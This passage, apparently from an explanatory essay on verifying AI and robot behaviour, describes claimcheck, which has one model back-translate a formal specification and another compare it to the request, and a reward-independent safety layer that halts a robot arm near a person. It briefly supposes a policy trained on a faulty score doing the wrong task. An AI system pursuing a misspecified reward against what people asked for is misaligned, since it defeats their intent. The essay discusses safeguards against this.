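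AI can also help check specifications. In *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026), one language model translates a formal specification back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model checks whether the translation and the request express the same guarantee. If a developer had formalised "open the middle drawer" as "some drawer is open", this comparison should expose the mistake. It would help less with a robot that opens both drawers, because the request doesn't mention that case.

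A proof can also cover something narrower than the whole progress score. A commenter on the *Limitations* essay objects that it criticises impossibly broad guarantees, when Dalrymple and colleagues also propose limited ones, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. For a robot, the limited guarantee might cover collisions instead of progress. Wan and colleagues describe a safety layer for a robot arm that learns beside a person, tested in simulation with recorded human movements. The layer allows an action only if the arm can stop completely before the person could come within reach, and otherwise halts it. A policy trained on a faulty score might still open the wrong drawer, but because the layer doesn't depend on the reward, it would still stop the arm before the person could reach it.
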